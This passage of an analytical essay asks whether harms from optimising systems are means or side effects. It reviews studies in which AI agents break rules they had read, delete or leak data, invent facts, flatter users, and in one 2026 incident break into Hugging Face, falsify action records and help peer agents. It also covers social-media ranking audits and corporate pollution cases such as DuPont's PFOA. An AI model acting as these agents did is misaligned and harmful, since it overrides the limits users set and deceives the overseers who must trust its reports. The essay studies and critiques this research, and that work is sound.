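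*CoffeeBench* (2026) provides a useful baseline without a target. Its agents ran competing coffee businesses with the sole goal of maximising net income, and none of them traded with a rival roaster or sent one a message. If the agents colluded after the experimenters added a sales target and a threat of replacement, an existing habit could not explain the collusion.

A high violation rate in one scenario doesn't show that models generally prefer to hit targets. Li and colleagues compared two scenarios in which the agent checked experimental data against statistical thresholds and wrote a report. Models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

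The researchers also asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards. The eleven models that committed violations recognised between 61% and 96% of their violations as unethical. This shows that they could usually identify the misconduct in hindsight, but not that they foresaw the harm when they acted, as oblique intent would require. The benchmark also relied on language models to decide which violations were intentional, with no human check, which is a weakness because intention is what is in dispute.

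Newer models were not reliably better. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. In the other seven families that Li and colleagues compared, the changes were within sampling error.

### Rules that agents read and break

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to detect violations, so its counts don't depend on anyone's judgement of intent. Each of its 97 workplace scenarios contains something the agent must leave alone, such as a payment that lacks an approval or records under a legal hold, and the program checks whether the agent changed it. In every task with a rule, the agent can fully meet its goal only by breaking the rule, so the best honest outcome is to do part of the work and report back.

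The researchers tested twelve open models, whose developers publish their parameters. They put the rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task referred to. They also ran each task with and without *persistence*, where they told the agent not to stop until it had finished and sent it back to work up to six times.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
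|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These averages hide large differences. For rules in documents, with persistence, the rates ran from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

Ignorance of the rule explains very little of this. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. The most common reason it gave for overriding the rule was the user's goal.

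Half of the extra violations under persistence happened before the agent had received any reminder, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause them. Persistence also nearly doubled the typical number of tool calls, and longer runs give an agent more chances to make mistakes. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that longer tasks and unreliable tools alone made agents fail more of the user's explicit requirements. Lee and colleagues partly addressed the effect of run length by sending agents a notice whenever they stopped, with no instruction to continue. The notice made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons.

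Changing the protected item was a means here, because the researchers had designed the tasks so that the agent had to change it to complete them fully. In 52 of 178 sampled violations, the agent took an emergency route after finding the normal one blocked, much as Terror Bomber would follow the children to another building. But the harm the rule was meant to prevent may still have been a side effect. For example, if an agent deletes mailboxes under a legal hold to free up storage, the loss of evidence does not help free the space.

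A version that kept the rule but gave agents a permitted way to finish would test this directly. Agents that break the rule only to finish should take the permitted route. Lee and colleagues' version without any rule instead tests whether agents will take the action when nothing forbids it.

Breaking a rule doesn't always help agents meet the target. In one experiment in *EAIR* (2026), several agents handled a simulated customer under a quarterly compensation cap of $40, and each could approve up to $20 alone. They exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 episodes, 47 of them through payments that were individually permitted. Stronger pressure to meet the service target raised the average payout from $62.83 to $71.96, but the success rate stayed at 7.3%.

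The overspending may have been a failed attempt to meet the target, or a by-product of several agents each making a payment that looked acceptable. The strong-pressure condition changed the prompt, the dashboard and the manager's warnings together, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. An experimenter could instead tell the agents that compensation doesn't affect whether they meet the target. Payments would then fall if the agents had been making them to meet it.

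### Blind goal-directedness

In the examples so far, a target conflicts with a rule. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) instead studied agents that operate a desktop computer and may do damage during an ordinary request. They define *blind goal-directedness* as a tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. A third of their 90 tasks look harmless until the agent opens the relevant file, a third leave out information the agent needs, and a third are contradictory or impossible.

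A language model judged whether each of nine agents proposed a harmful course of action and whether the agent carried it out. On average, agents proposed a harmful course of action in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. The judge agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs. The researchers had refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so the figures don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

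Two small models proposed harmful actions in well over 80% of tasks but completed only about a fifth of the actions. They were less dangerous mainly because they were less competent. Counting only completed harms would have made them look more careful than Claude Opus 4, which proposed harm in 63.3% of tasks and completed it in 38.9%.

The term covers different kinds of harm. One agent was asked to share an agenda with colleagues and sent the whole document, including private notes. The leak was a side effect, because the colleagues needed only the agenda. Another agent was asked to minimise a user's tax and invented personal circumstances, and these false statements were a means of reducing the bill. In a third case, a user asked for settings that would expose the files they wanted to protect, so the agent's harmful action was what the user had ordered.

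Each of these readings would need a separate control to confirm it. For the agenda, the experimenter could move the private notes to another file. An agent that had sent them only because they were in the document would then not send them. For the tax form, the experimenter could fix the bill at zero whatever the user's circumstances, so that the agent would have no reason to invent any.

Shayegani and colleagues varied the instructions by telling agents to consider safety and context, and to pause and reflect before each step. Harmful proposals fell from 84.4% to 44.4% of tasks for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. This suggests that some of the harm came from inattention, although the added instructions also gave the agents a new goal to weigh against the user's. Inattention can't explain every case, because some agents described the danger correctly and went ahead anyway,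 sometimes citing the user's request.

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, but later work has found similar behaviour. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a search for harmless-looking requests that led Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause damage. Of the 437 requests that did so, 100 asked for a clean or tidy result, and the agent responded by deleting or resetting too much. When an agent deletes files as a means to a tidy folder, losing the only backup is a side effect.

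Two other benchmarks focus on this kind of damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which an agent completes a harmless task but also causes unintended harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) has 201 tasks and checks separately whether the agent met its goal and whether it changed anything it had no authority to change. Separate results are useful because damage that is equally common in failed and successful runs probably didn't contribute to success.

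### Moloch's Bargain

In these experiments on language model agents, the target came from a prompt. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead trained models to win over an audience and measured whether the models became more deceptive. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts about news stories, under instructions to stay truthful.

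For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to produce the pitch that the majority preferred. A second method, *text feedback*, also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same for candidates and news stories, with 1,024 items of each kind for training and another 1,024 for testing. The researchers used a separate model, GPT-4o, to check for false or harmful content.

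The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50%.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
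| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen on social media, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by about four in 1,024. Llama's posts became more popular, but a smaller share of them were false.

The findings also depend partly on how the simulated audience is described. When El and Zou used age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies, populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches still increased on average, while election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

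A false claim is a means if the model makes it to win the sale. El and Zou's results don't show that the false claims increased sales. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts gained engagement while becoming more accurate. In another test, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this may have been because the style was livelier.

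One of the misleading pitches said that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Training may have rewarded specific detail in general, and the model may then have invented details when it had none. If so, the falsehood was a by-product of learning to be specific. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not penalise invented details.

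To test whether false claims increase sales, an experimenter could replace each one in the trained model's pitches with an equally specific true claim and run the contest again. If the pitches lost their advantage, the false claims had been helping, and training had selected for them. This would not show whether the model was pursuing sales when it wrote them. To test that, the experimenter could tell the trained model that the customer has already bought the product and only needs a description for their records. A model that had been lying to make the sale would have no reason to keep lying, while one that had only picked up a habit of inventing details would probably still mention the silicone.

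## Field studies and incident reports on deployed AI systems

Social media companies train ranking programs on the reactions of real audiences, rather than the simulated ones El and Zou used to train their models. The programs predict which posts each user will click on, answer or share, and put the likeliest near the top of the feed. Outsiders can rarely run the controlled tests that would show whether an outcome is a means or a side effect in these systems, so they rely on company statements, audits and incident reports.

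### Facebook's changes of objective

In the 2019 thread reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier. The company's announcements roughly match his dates, although they more often describe adding measures than replacing them.

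Ranking articles by clicks favours headlines that withhold what the article says. In 2014, according to Fortune (2016), Facebook said it would start noting when people returned to the feed immediately after clicking. Its reasoning, reproduced by the journalism site Nieman Lab, was that someone who comes straight back probably hasn't found what they wanted. If a program counts only clicks, readers' disappointment is a side effect, because the program would rank the same headlines just as highly if every reader enjoyed the article. A publisher who writes such a headline to attract readers, however, is withholding information as a means to that end.

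In June 2015 Facebook also began to count how long people spent looking at a post. Yu and Tas (2015), in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, explained that likes, comments and shares did not always show what people found meaningful. The next year the company added the time people spent reading articles to its ranking. It had foreseen that this could have the side effect of favouring articles merely for being long, so the ranking would look at time "within a threshold", according to Facebook's *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (2016).

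The largest change came in January 2018, when Mosseri's *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) announced that the feed would give priority to posts that start conversations and "meaningful interactions" between people. Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018) reported that Facebook would also stop measuring success by time spent and look at engagement such as comments instead. Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news* quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as writing that he was changing "the goal I give our product teams". That was a goal for employees, whereas Mosseri was describing what the program would rank highly. A team aiming for meaningful interactions can still build a program that counts comments, including angry ones.

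Huddleston (2018) reported in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* that by the end of that month Facebook was presenting a fall in time spent as a sign that the change was working. A company that wanted people's time for its own sake would be unlikely to treat the loss as a success, so time was more likely a means to something else. Zuckerberg's remark that Facebook would be "stronger over the long term" fits a company that was giving up some use now to protect its business later, but it also fits one that sincerely wanted its users to have better conversations.

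LeCun was therefore right that Facebook could change its objective, and it did so several times. But Russell took the changes as proof that the first objective had been wrong. He added that the feed was presumably still optimising some fixed objective, inside a corporation that was itself maximising profit. The announcements don't refute him, because comments counted towards a post's rank both before and after 2018, and each new signal was another measure of how users reacted.

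### The audit of Twitter's feed

Twitter, now called X, published part of its ranking code in 2023, so outsiders know more about its objective. The program predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting a tweet, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes, and gave some more weight than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

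Suppose only likes and replies count, with weights of 1 and 27. A tweet with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply (all probabilities here are invented) scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. A tweet with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85. The second tweet ranks higher, although people are less likely to like it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested what Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for each person, while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. This chronological feed served as the comparison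 because it reflected the user's choices about whom to follow but not the ranking.

Participants then saw the tweets from both feeds in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, its hostility towards the side they opposed, and how it made them feel about each side. The table gives the average difference between the feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied in the chronological feed.

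| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

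The effects on readers are modest, but the researchers registered their analysis in advance, and the results held after correction for the 26 outcomes tested. Labelling the tweets with GPT-4 produced similar findings about their content. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the exact figures may not apply to all users.

Users said they would rather not see the political tweets that Twitter's engagement feed chose, but Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with that feed than with the chronological one. Someone who inferred preferences only from behaviour would therefore conclude that users preferred the engagement feed.

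Milli and colleagues also built a third feed by re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets according to what that person had said they wanted. This feed contained less anger and partisanship, mainly because it removed tweets from the opposing side, but hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Optimising for what people say they want could therefore have its own side effect of showing them fewer opposing views. With so few tweets to choose from, the researchers couldn't tell whether a larger supply of civil tweets from the other side would have avoided this.

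### Was division a means to engagement?

Twitter's objective, as published, does not reward division itself, so there is no reason in the record to call division an end. It is harder to say whether it was a means. Hostility itself may have provoked the replies that the program was predicting, and so helped to produce the score. Alternatively, hostile tweets may often have concerned dramatic news or come from popular accounts, and users may have responded to those features instead. The program would then have promoted hostility only because it accompanied them.

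The audit recorded which tweets ranked highly but did not vary a tweet's tone while holding its subject and author fixed. An experimenter could rewrite hostile tweets in a civil tone and see whether predicted engagement fell. Milli and colleagues cite one similar experiment, in which Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down people's feeds and found no fall in likes and shares. This suggests hostility was not necessary for likes and shares, but Twitter's objective gave much more weight to replies.

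The hostility of the tweets and readers' worse feelings about the other side are separate outcomes. If a program scores each tweet by the immediate response to it, feelings that arise afterwards cannot raise that tweet's score, so they are a side effect. They could become useful if they made people reply more often the following week and the program learned from that. The audit captured each person's feed too briefly to detect this, and it did not show that the feelings lasted. Milli and colleagues discuss a 2023 study in which Guess and colleagues changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other side.

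The recommender diagram from Everitt and colleagues allows for an incentive to change users, and Russell claims in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that programs that maximise clicks will in fact learn to make people more predictable. His only support is a magazine article he co-wrote. A proper test would follow users for months, measure whether they became more predictable, and check whether the program still chose the same posts when it could gain nothing from making users more predictable.

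In autumn 2024, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed by posts in the users' feeds. They then compared the order of each person's values with the order in the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly, and −1 that one reversed the other. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed, but −0.15 for the values that X's ranking favoured when it selected from those posts.

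Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the program then shows them more such posts. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. But replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, and the data on people's own engagement came from just 149 participants. Epstein and colleagues say that others still need to test the mechanism causally. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) summarises the findings too broadly in stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts show the opposite.

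In an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, the researchers wrote the ranking objective themselves, unlike in the audits. They compared three feeds over two months (Northwestern University, 2026). One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one showed the newest first. The third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who posted very often, and more to constructive posts. Kellogg Insight reports that the engagement feed amplified toxic content and made users think politics was more polarised, while the third feed reduced divisive content and increased enjoyment. The researchers designed the engagement feed to find engaging posts, so amplifying toxicity was not part of its objective. However, the third feed changed several things at once, so the comparison does not isolate what toxicity contributed to engagement.

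### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

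OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI initially judged that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

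Invented scores for two answers to the same question show how this could happen:

| | Main signal | User approval | Total with weights 80:20 | Total with weights 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores highest once approval has more than about 43% of the weight. An objective can include the right things and still lead to a bad outcome because it weights them wrongly, as in the results from Cross and colleagues.

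On OpenAI's account, flattery was a means to approval in the training process, but that doesn't show that the model flattered people in order to get good ratings. The model may only have learned a habit of agreeing. Telling it that the user has already rated the answer would help to distinguish these possibilities, as in the similar test suggested for El and Zou's sales pitches. Rash decisions that users made after such encouragement look like a side effect in either case, because a thumbs-up counts the same in training whatever the user does next.

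In its first statement on the model's flattery, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It added that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, "can have unintended side effects". That phrase fairly describes the company's intentions, but it leaves out that training had probably rewarded the flattery.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update anyway because its other evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Those user trials were unlikely to expose the problem, since they partly measured the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the training had rewarded. If OpenAI's account is complete, the company knew of a risk but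 was far from the virtual certainty of harm that oblique intent requires.

OpenAI withdrew the whole update, which had also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, so the rollback could not show how much the ratings had contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with every change except the new ratings signal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks that were often impossible. On that reading, the intrusion was only a means of passing the test.

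The evidence for this motive comes largely from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Such reasoning can leave out what actually drove a decision, or make up a reason for it. It is more credible than usual here because the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, which they would probably have left out if they had been trying to look innocent. The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale, but the agents did not seem interested in altering their written reasoning.

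The agents' actions partly match what they wrote. They became less interested in Hugging Face when the intrusion produced nothing useful about the scoring, although many of the runs also ended at about that time. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so they can't have been pursuing only a passing score on their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues attribute the agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their peers.

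### What companies disclose

Twitter was unusual in publishing its code, and published code soon goes out of date. Epstein and colleagues studied X's feed in autumn 2024 but took the weight on replies from the code released in 2023, so the weight may have changed by then. Facebook announced which signals its feed used but gave no formula that anyone could check.

Good comparisons are also rare, because outsiders usually cannot assign users at random to different versions of a product, as the company can. In the Twitter audit, the ranking influenced even the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and may learn to write the kind of post it promotes. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison could therefore understate the ranking's long-term effects.

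Companies also write much of the record themselves. The explanation of GPT-4o's flattery depends on OpenAI's description of its own training. The Hugging Face investigators had more independence, since they took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Still, they worked on OpenAI's premises for only six days in total, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their scope also excluded earlier incidents during training, which might have helped to show whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR, the AI evaluation organisation where two of the investigators work, has called for independent investigations that try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

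## How the incentives of firms and regulators bear on the question

A company's choice of objective for a system, and its decision to keep that objective after seeing the results, depend on what the company stood to gain. Even a complete record of how it trained the system would not explain those choices. But people disagree about whether a company is itself an optimising system with preferences, or just a group of people who want different things and work under the same rules.

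### Rival views of the corporation

Russell, following Danny Hillis, treats a corporation as a machine for maximising profit. In the column that the NZ Herald reprinted, he gave shareholder capitalism as an example of a system with a bad objective. Quiet Babylon's blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* suggests that pursuing profit may for a long time have been close to, but not the same as, improving people's lives. In the ten-unit example, likewise, extra output helped people at first and harmed them later. The post is only quick speculation, and its author says it needs about a million caveats.

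LeCun accepted part of this view. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described corporations and governments as superhuman entities whose objectives societies have been correcting by law for millennia. He argued that a law adds a term to someone's objective. For example, not stealing becomes a subgoal because it avoids punishment. He admitted that this sometimes fails with corporations and governments, and called the failure a more immediate existential threat than AI. He expected machines to be easier to correct because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while lawmakers can only reward or penalise what people and companies do.

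Russell agreed that governments can measure air pollution fairly easily and charge for it, "unless the offender is too powerful". He thought it much harder to put a price on manipulating people's preferences. Bengio suggested penalising companies that hurt the common good even when they break no explicit law. He worried that more powerful organisations find it easier to exploit gaps in the rules.

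All three therefore accept that laws can change what a company does, but they disagree about how much influence companies have over lawmaking. If a company's decisions can affect the rules, and the rules affect its profits, the company may have an incentive to control the rules that are supposed to correct it.

Other writers doubt that a company is unified enough to have an objective. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition of people with conflicting goals. Sales staff want low prices and full warehouses, while accountants want high margins and little stock. According to Cyert and March, firms rarely reconcile such goals and instead attend to them one at a time, as each becomes pressing.

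### Can a company have preferences?

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can have attitudes of its own. Their case starts from a problem with voting. Suppose that the grid company will fit carbon capture equipment to its coal plant if, and only if, the emissions do serious harm and the equipment works. Its three directors disagree:

| Director | Do the emissions do serious harm? | Does the equipment work? | Fit the equipment? |
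|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board that took a majority vote on every question would accept both reasons for fitting the equipment and then refuse to fit it. List and Pettit proved that no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent answers for every possible combination of members whose own answers are consistent.

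The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the reasons and letting the conclusion follow. It will then install the equipment, although two of the three directors think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its positions consistent must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. One cannot work out such a group's view on a question by counting its members' views.

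Many economists would reply that this adds nothing to the facts about the three directors. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling called the company a legal fiction that connects a set of contracts between individuals, and compared its behaviour to that of a market. Wheat prices rise predictably in a drought, but nobody thinks the wheat market wants them to. On this view, the equipment arrives because three people followed a rule they had adopted, and the explanation doesn't need a fourth preference belonging to the company.

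List and Pettit can accept that the directors' opinions and the voting rule fully determine the result. The comparison with a market is weaker than it looks, because a board compares the available options and selects one, and nothing in a market does that. A company may keep choosing the more profitable plan after all its managers have left, because its budgets, bonuses and promotion rules still favour that plan. If its choice changes when a different plan becomes more profitable, it meets the definition of an outcome preference. The individualists are still right that a company's unity has limits, since there may be no fact about what it prefers when its departments disagree and no procedure settles the matter.

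Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, so a business that makes a product to earn profits qualifies. The same thing can be an agent in one context and not in another. For example, a robot is an agent while it is working and a piece of metal when someone recycles it.

As long as pollution and profit rise together, a company that wants only profit behaves like one that wants pollution too. The claim that one can translate back and forth between an agent's goals and its actions is therefore too strong for companies, as it was for the dispatcher. Outsiders learn more about a company's goals when something changes the connection between pollution and profit, or when internal documents become public.

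### Why a company leaves a known harm alone

The standard economic account of pollution comes from Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou compared what an activity yields to the person who pays for it with what it yields to society. In one of his examples, sparks from railway engines damage the woods beside the line. If the railway does not have to compensate the owners, it will run trains whose benefits are smaller than the damage they do. Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm done by each extra unit of the activity. The dispatcher switched to gas when its carbon price passed $30 a tonne, so this tax would make it switch if each tonne did $50 of harm but not if it did $20.

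Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that the people involved could sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. If a railway's sparks cost nearby landowners more than spark guards would, the landowners could pay the railway to fit the guards. This requires low bargaining costs, clear legal rights, and victims who know what is harming them.

A company can also cause harm through the way it pays its staff. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for an employee's time, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the rest.

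Suppose a plant manager works ten hours a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between production and preventing leaks. With *p* hours on production and *l* hours on leaks, her day is worth 100(√*p* + √*l*) dollars to the company. If the company asks her to split her time equally, the day is worth $447. The company then offers a bonus for output. She now works 14 hours, all on production, and the day is worth $374. She would have to work 20 hours to make up for the leaks she no longer prevents. Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of reasoning to explain why employers often pay a fixed salary even when they could measure part of an employee's output.

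The manager cuts her work on leaks to free time for production. The leaks are a side effect, because she would gain just as much if none occurred.

So far the bonus loses the company money, so the company has a reason to drop it once it notices. If leaks harm only the neighbours and nobody makes the company pay for them, the day is worth 100√*p* dollars to the company, which is $224 under the equal division and $374 under the bonus. The bonus still causes the same leaks, but the company no longer has a financial reason to change it.

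Korinek and Balwit make a similar distinction for AI. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one example, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves out race to avoid bias. The program infers race from names and addresses and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. In another, Mark builds a program that maximises engagement on a social network, finds that it greatly increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The program does what Mark wants, so the failure is one of social alignment.

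Better engineering might solve Ted's problem but not Mark's, because Mark already has the system he wants. Korinek and Balwit therefore think that social alignment usually requires outside pressure from laws, markets and social norms. They admit that nobody can achieve their ideal of weighing the welfare of everyone affected, and that societies will have to work with a more limited set of instructions that people can agree on.

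### Toxic releases after a change in liability

Companies often own factories through subsidiaries, which are separate companies whose debts the parent does not normally have to pay. A 1980 law lets the US Environmental Protection Agency make polluters pay to clean up contaminated land. Cleaning up a site on the agency's priority list has cost $43 million on average, which may be more than a subsidiary owns. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent then had to pay. Some required only that the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so, while others generally required that it had abused the legal separation between the two companies. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*.

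The ruling reduced the risk to parent companies in the regions with broad tests and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to estimate how liability affects pollution. They used reports that plants filed with the EPA from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared the change in emissions at plants in the affected regions with the change at plants elsewhere, allowing for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. They focused on releases to the ground, the main target of the cleanup law.

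| Outcome in the affected regions | Change relative to other regions |
|---|---|
| Toxic ground releases, all subsidiaries | 5–9% higher |
| Toxic ground releases, subsidiaries of publicly traded companies | about 17% higher |
| Toxic ground releases, plants with no parent company | no clear change |
| Changes to equipment or processes that reduce pollution | 15–17% lower |
| Output and employment | no clear change |

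Plants with no parent company are a useful check because the ruling should not have affected them, whereas a regional boom or a change in public attitudes probably would have. Emissions had also followed similar paths in the two groups of regions before 1998. The rise was about as large for chemicals known to harm people as for the others.

The size of the effect is less certain. Nearly 85% of the records showed no ground releases, so Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds released. With this method, the estimated percentage effect can depend on the unit of measurement. They report that adding 1,000 instead of one made no material difference. The legal rules also varied across only eleven court regions, which is few for this kind of comparison, although the result held when they left out any one region.

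Since output did not change, the plants seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention, not because they produced more. The companies had no apparent use for the extra pollution, so it was a side effect of saving money. Before the ruling, cleanup bills for toxic releases reduced the parent's profits, which gave the parent an incentive to limit the releases. The Supreme Court weakened that link between releases and profits, and releases rose.

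Share prices also support this conclusion. Parent companies with many plants in the affected regions gained roughly 1% relative to other parent companies in the days around the court's hearing. They made no similar gain around the ruling, perhaps because investors had already guessed the result.

The increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries and from parents that were close to financial distress or already faced environmental liabilities. It also came from companies whose executives stood to gain if the share price became more volatile. This gives the individualists some support, because it suggests that managers' personal incentives partly determined how a company responded. But emission reports cannot show what those managers knew about the harm.

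### DuPont's decision in 1984

Internal documents can sometimes fill that gap. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines thousands of documents that emerged from lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon, from a plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. An independent panel of scientists later linked the emissions to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

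In 1984 DuPont secretly tested tap water near the plant and found PFOA. Executives met to decide whether to give up the chemical, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they worried about losing a very profitable business. They chose to carry on as before, and DuPont more than doubled its production of PFOA.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, converting later amounts into their value in 1984.

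| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from continuing to use PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Cost of building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people living nearby | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements that DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |

The health figure covers only the six diseases and leaves out environmental damage, so the true harm was probably higher. Even that figure is about twenty times the cost of the incinerator, so carrying on without one was clearly a mistake for society.

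For DuPont's shareholders, however, an incinerator costing $18.8 million was worth buying only if the probability that the company would be found out and made to pay $100 million was above about 19%. The long delay before payment kept the expected penalty low. At the 9.8% annual discount rate that Shapira and Zingales used, the $670 million that DuPont agreed to pay in 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984. If all the payments had come ten years earlier, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have been worth buying at any probability above 7.4%.

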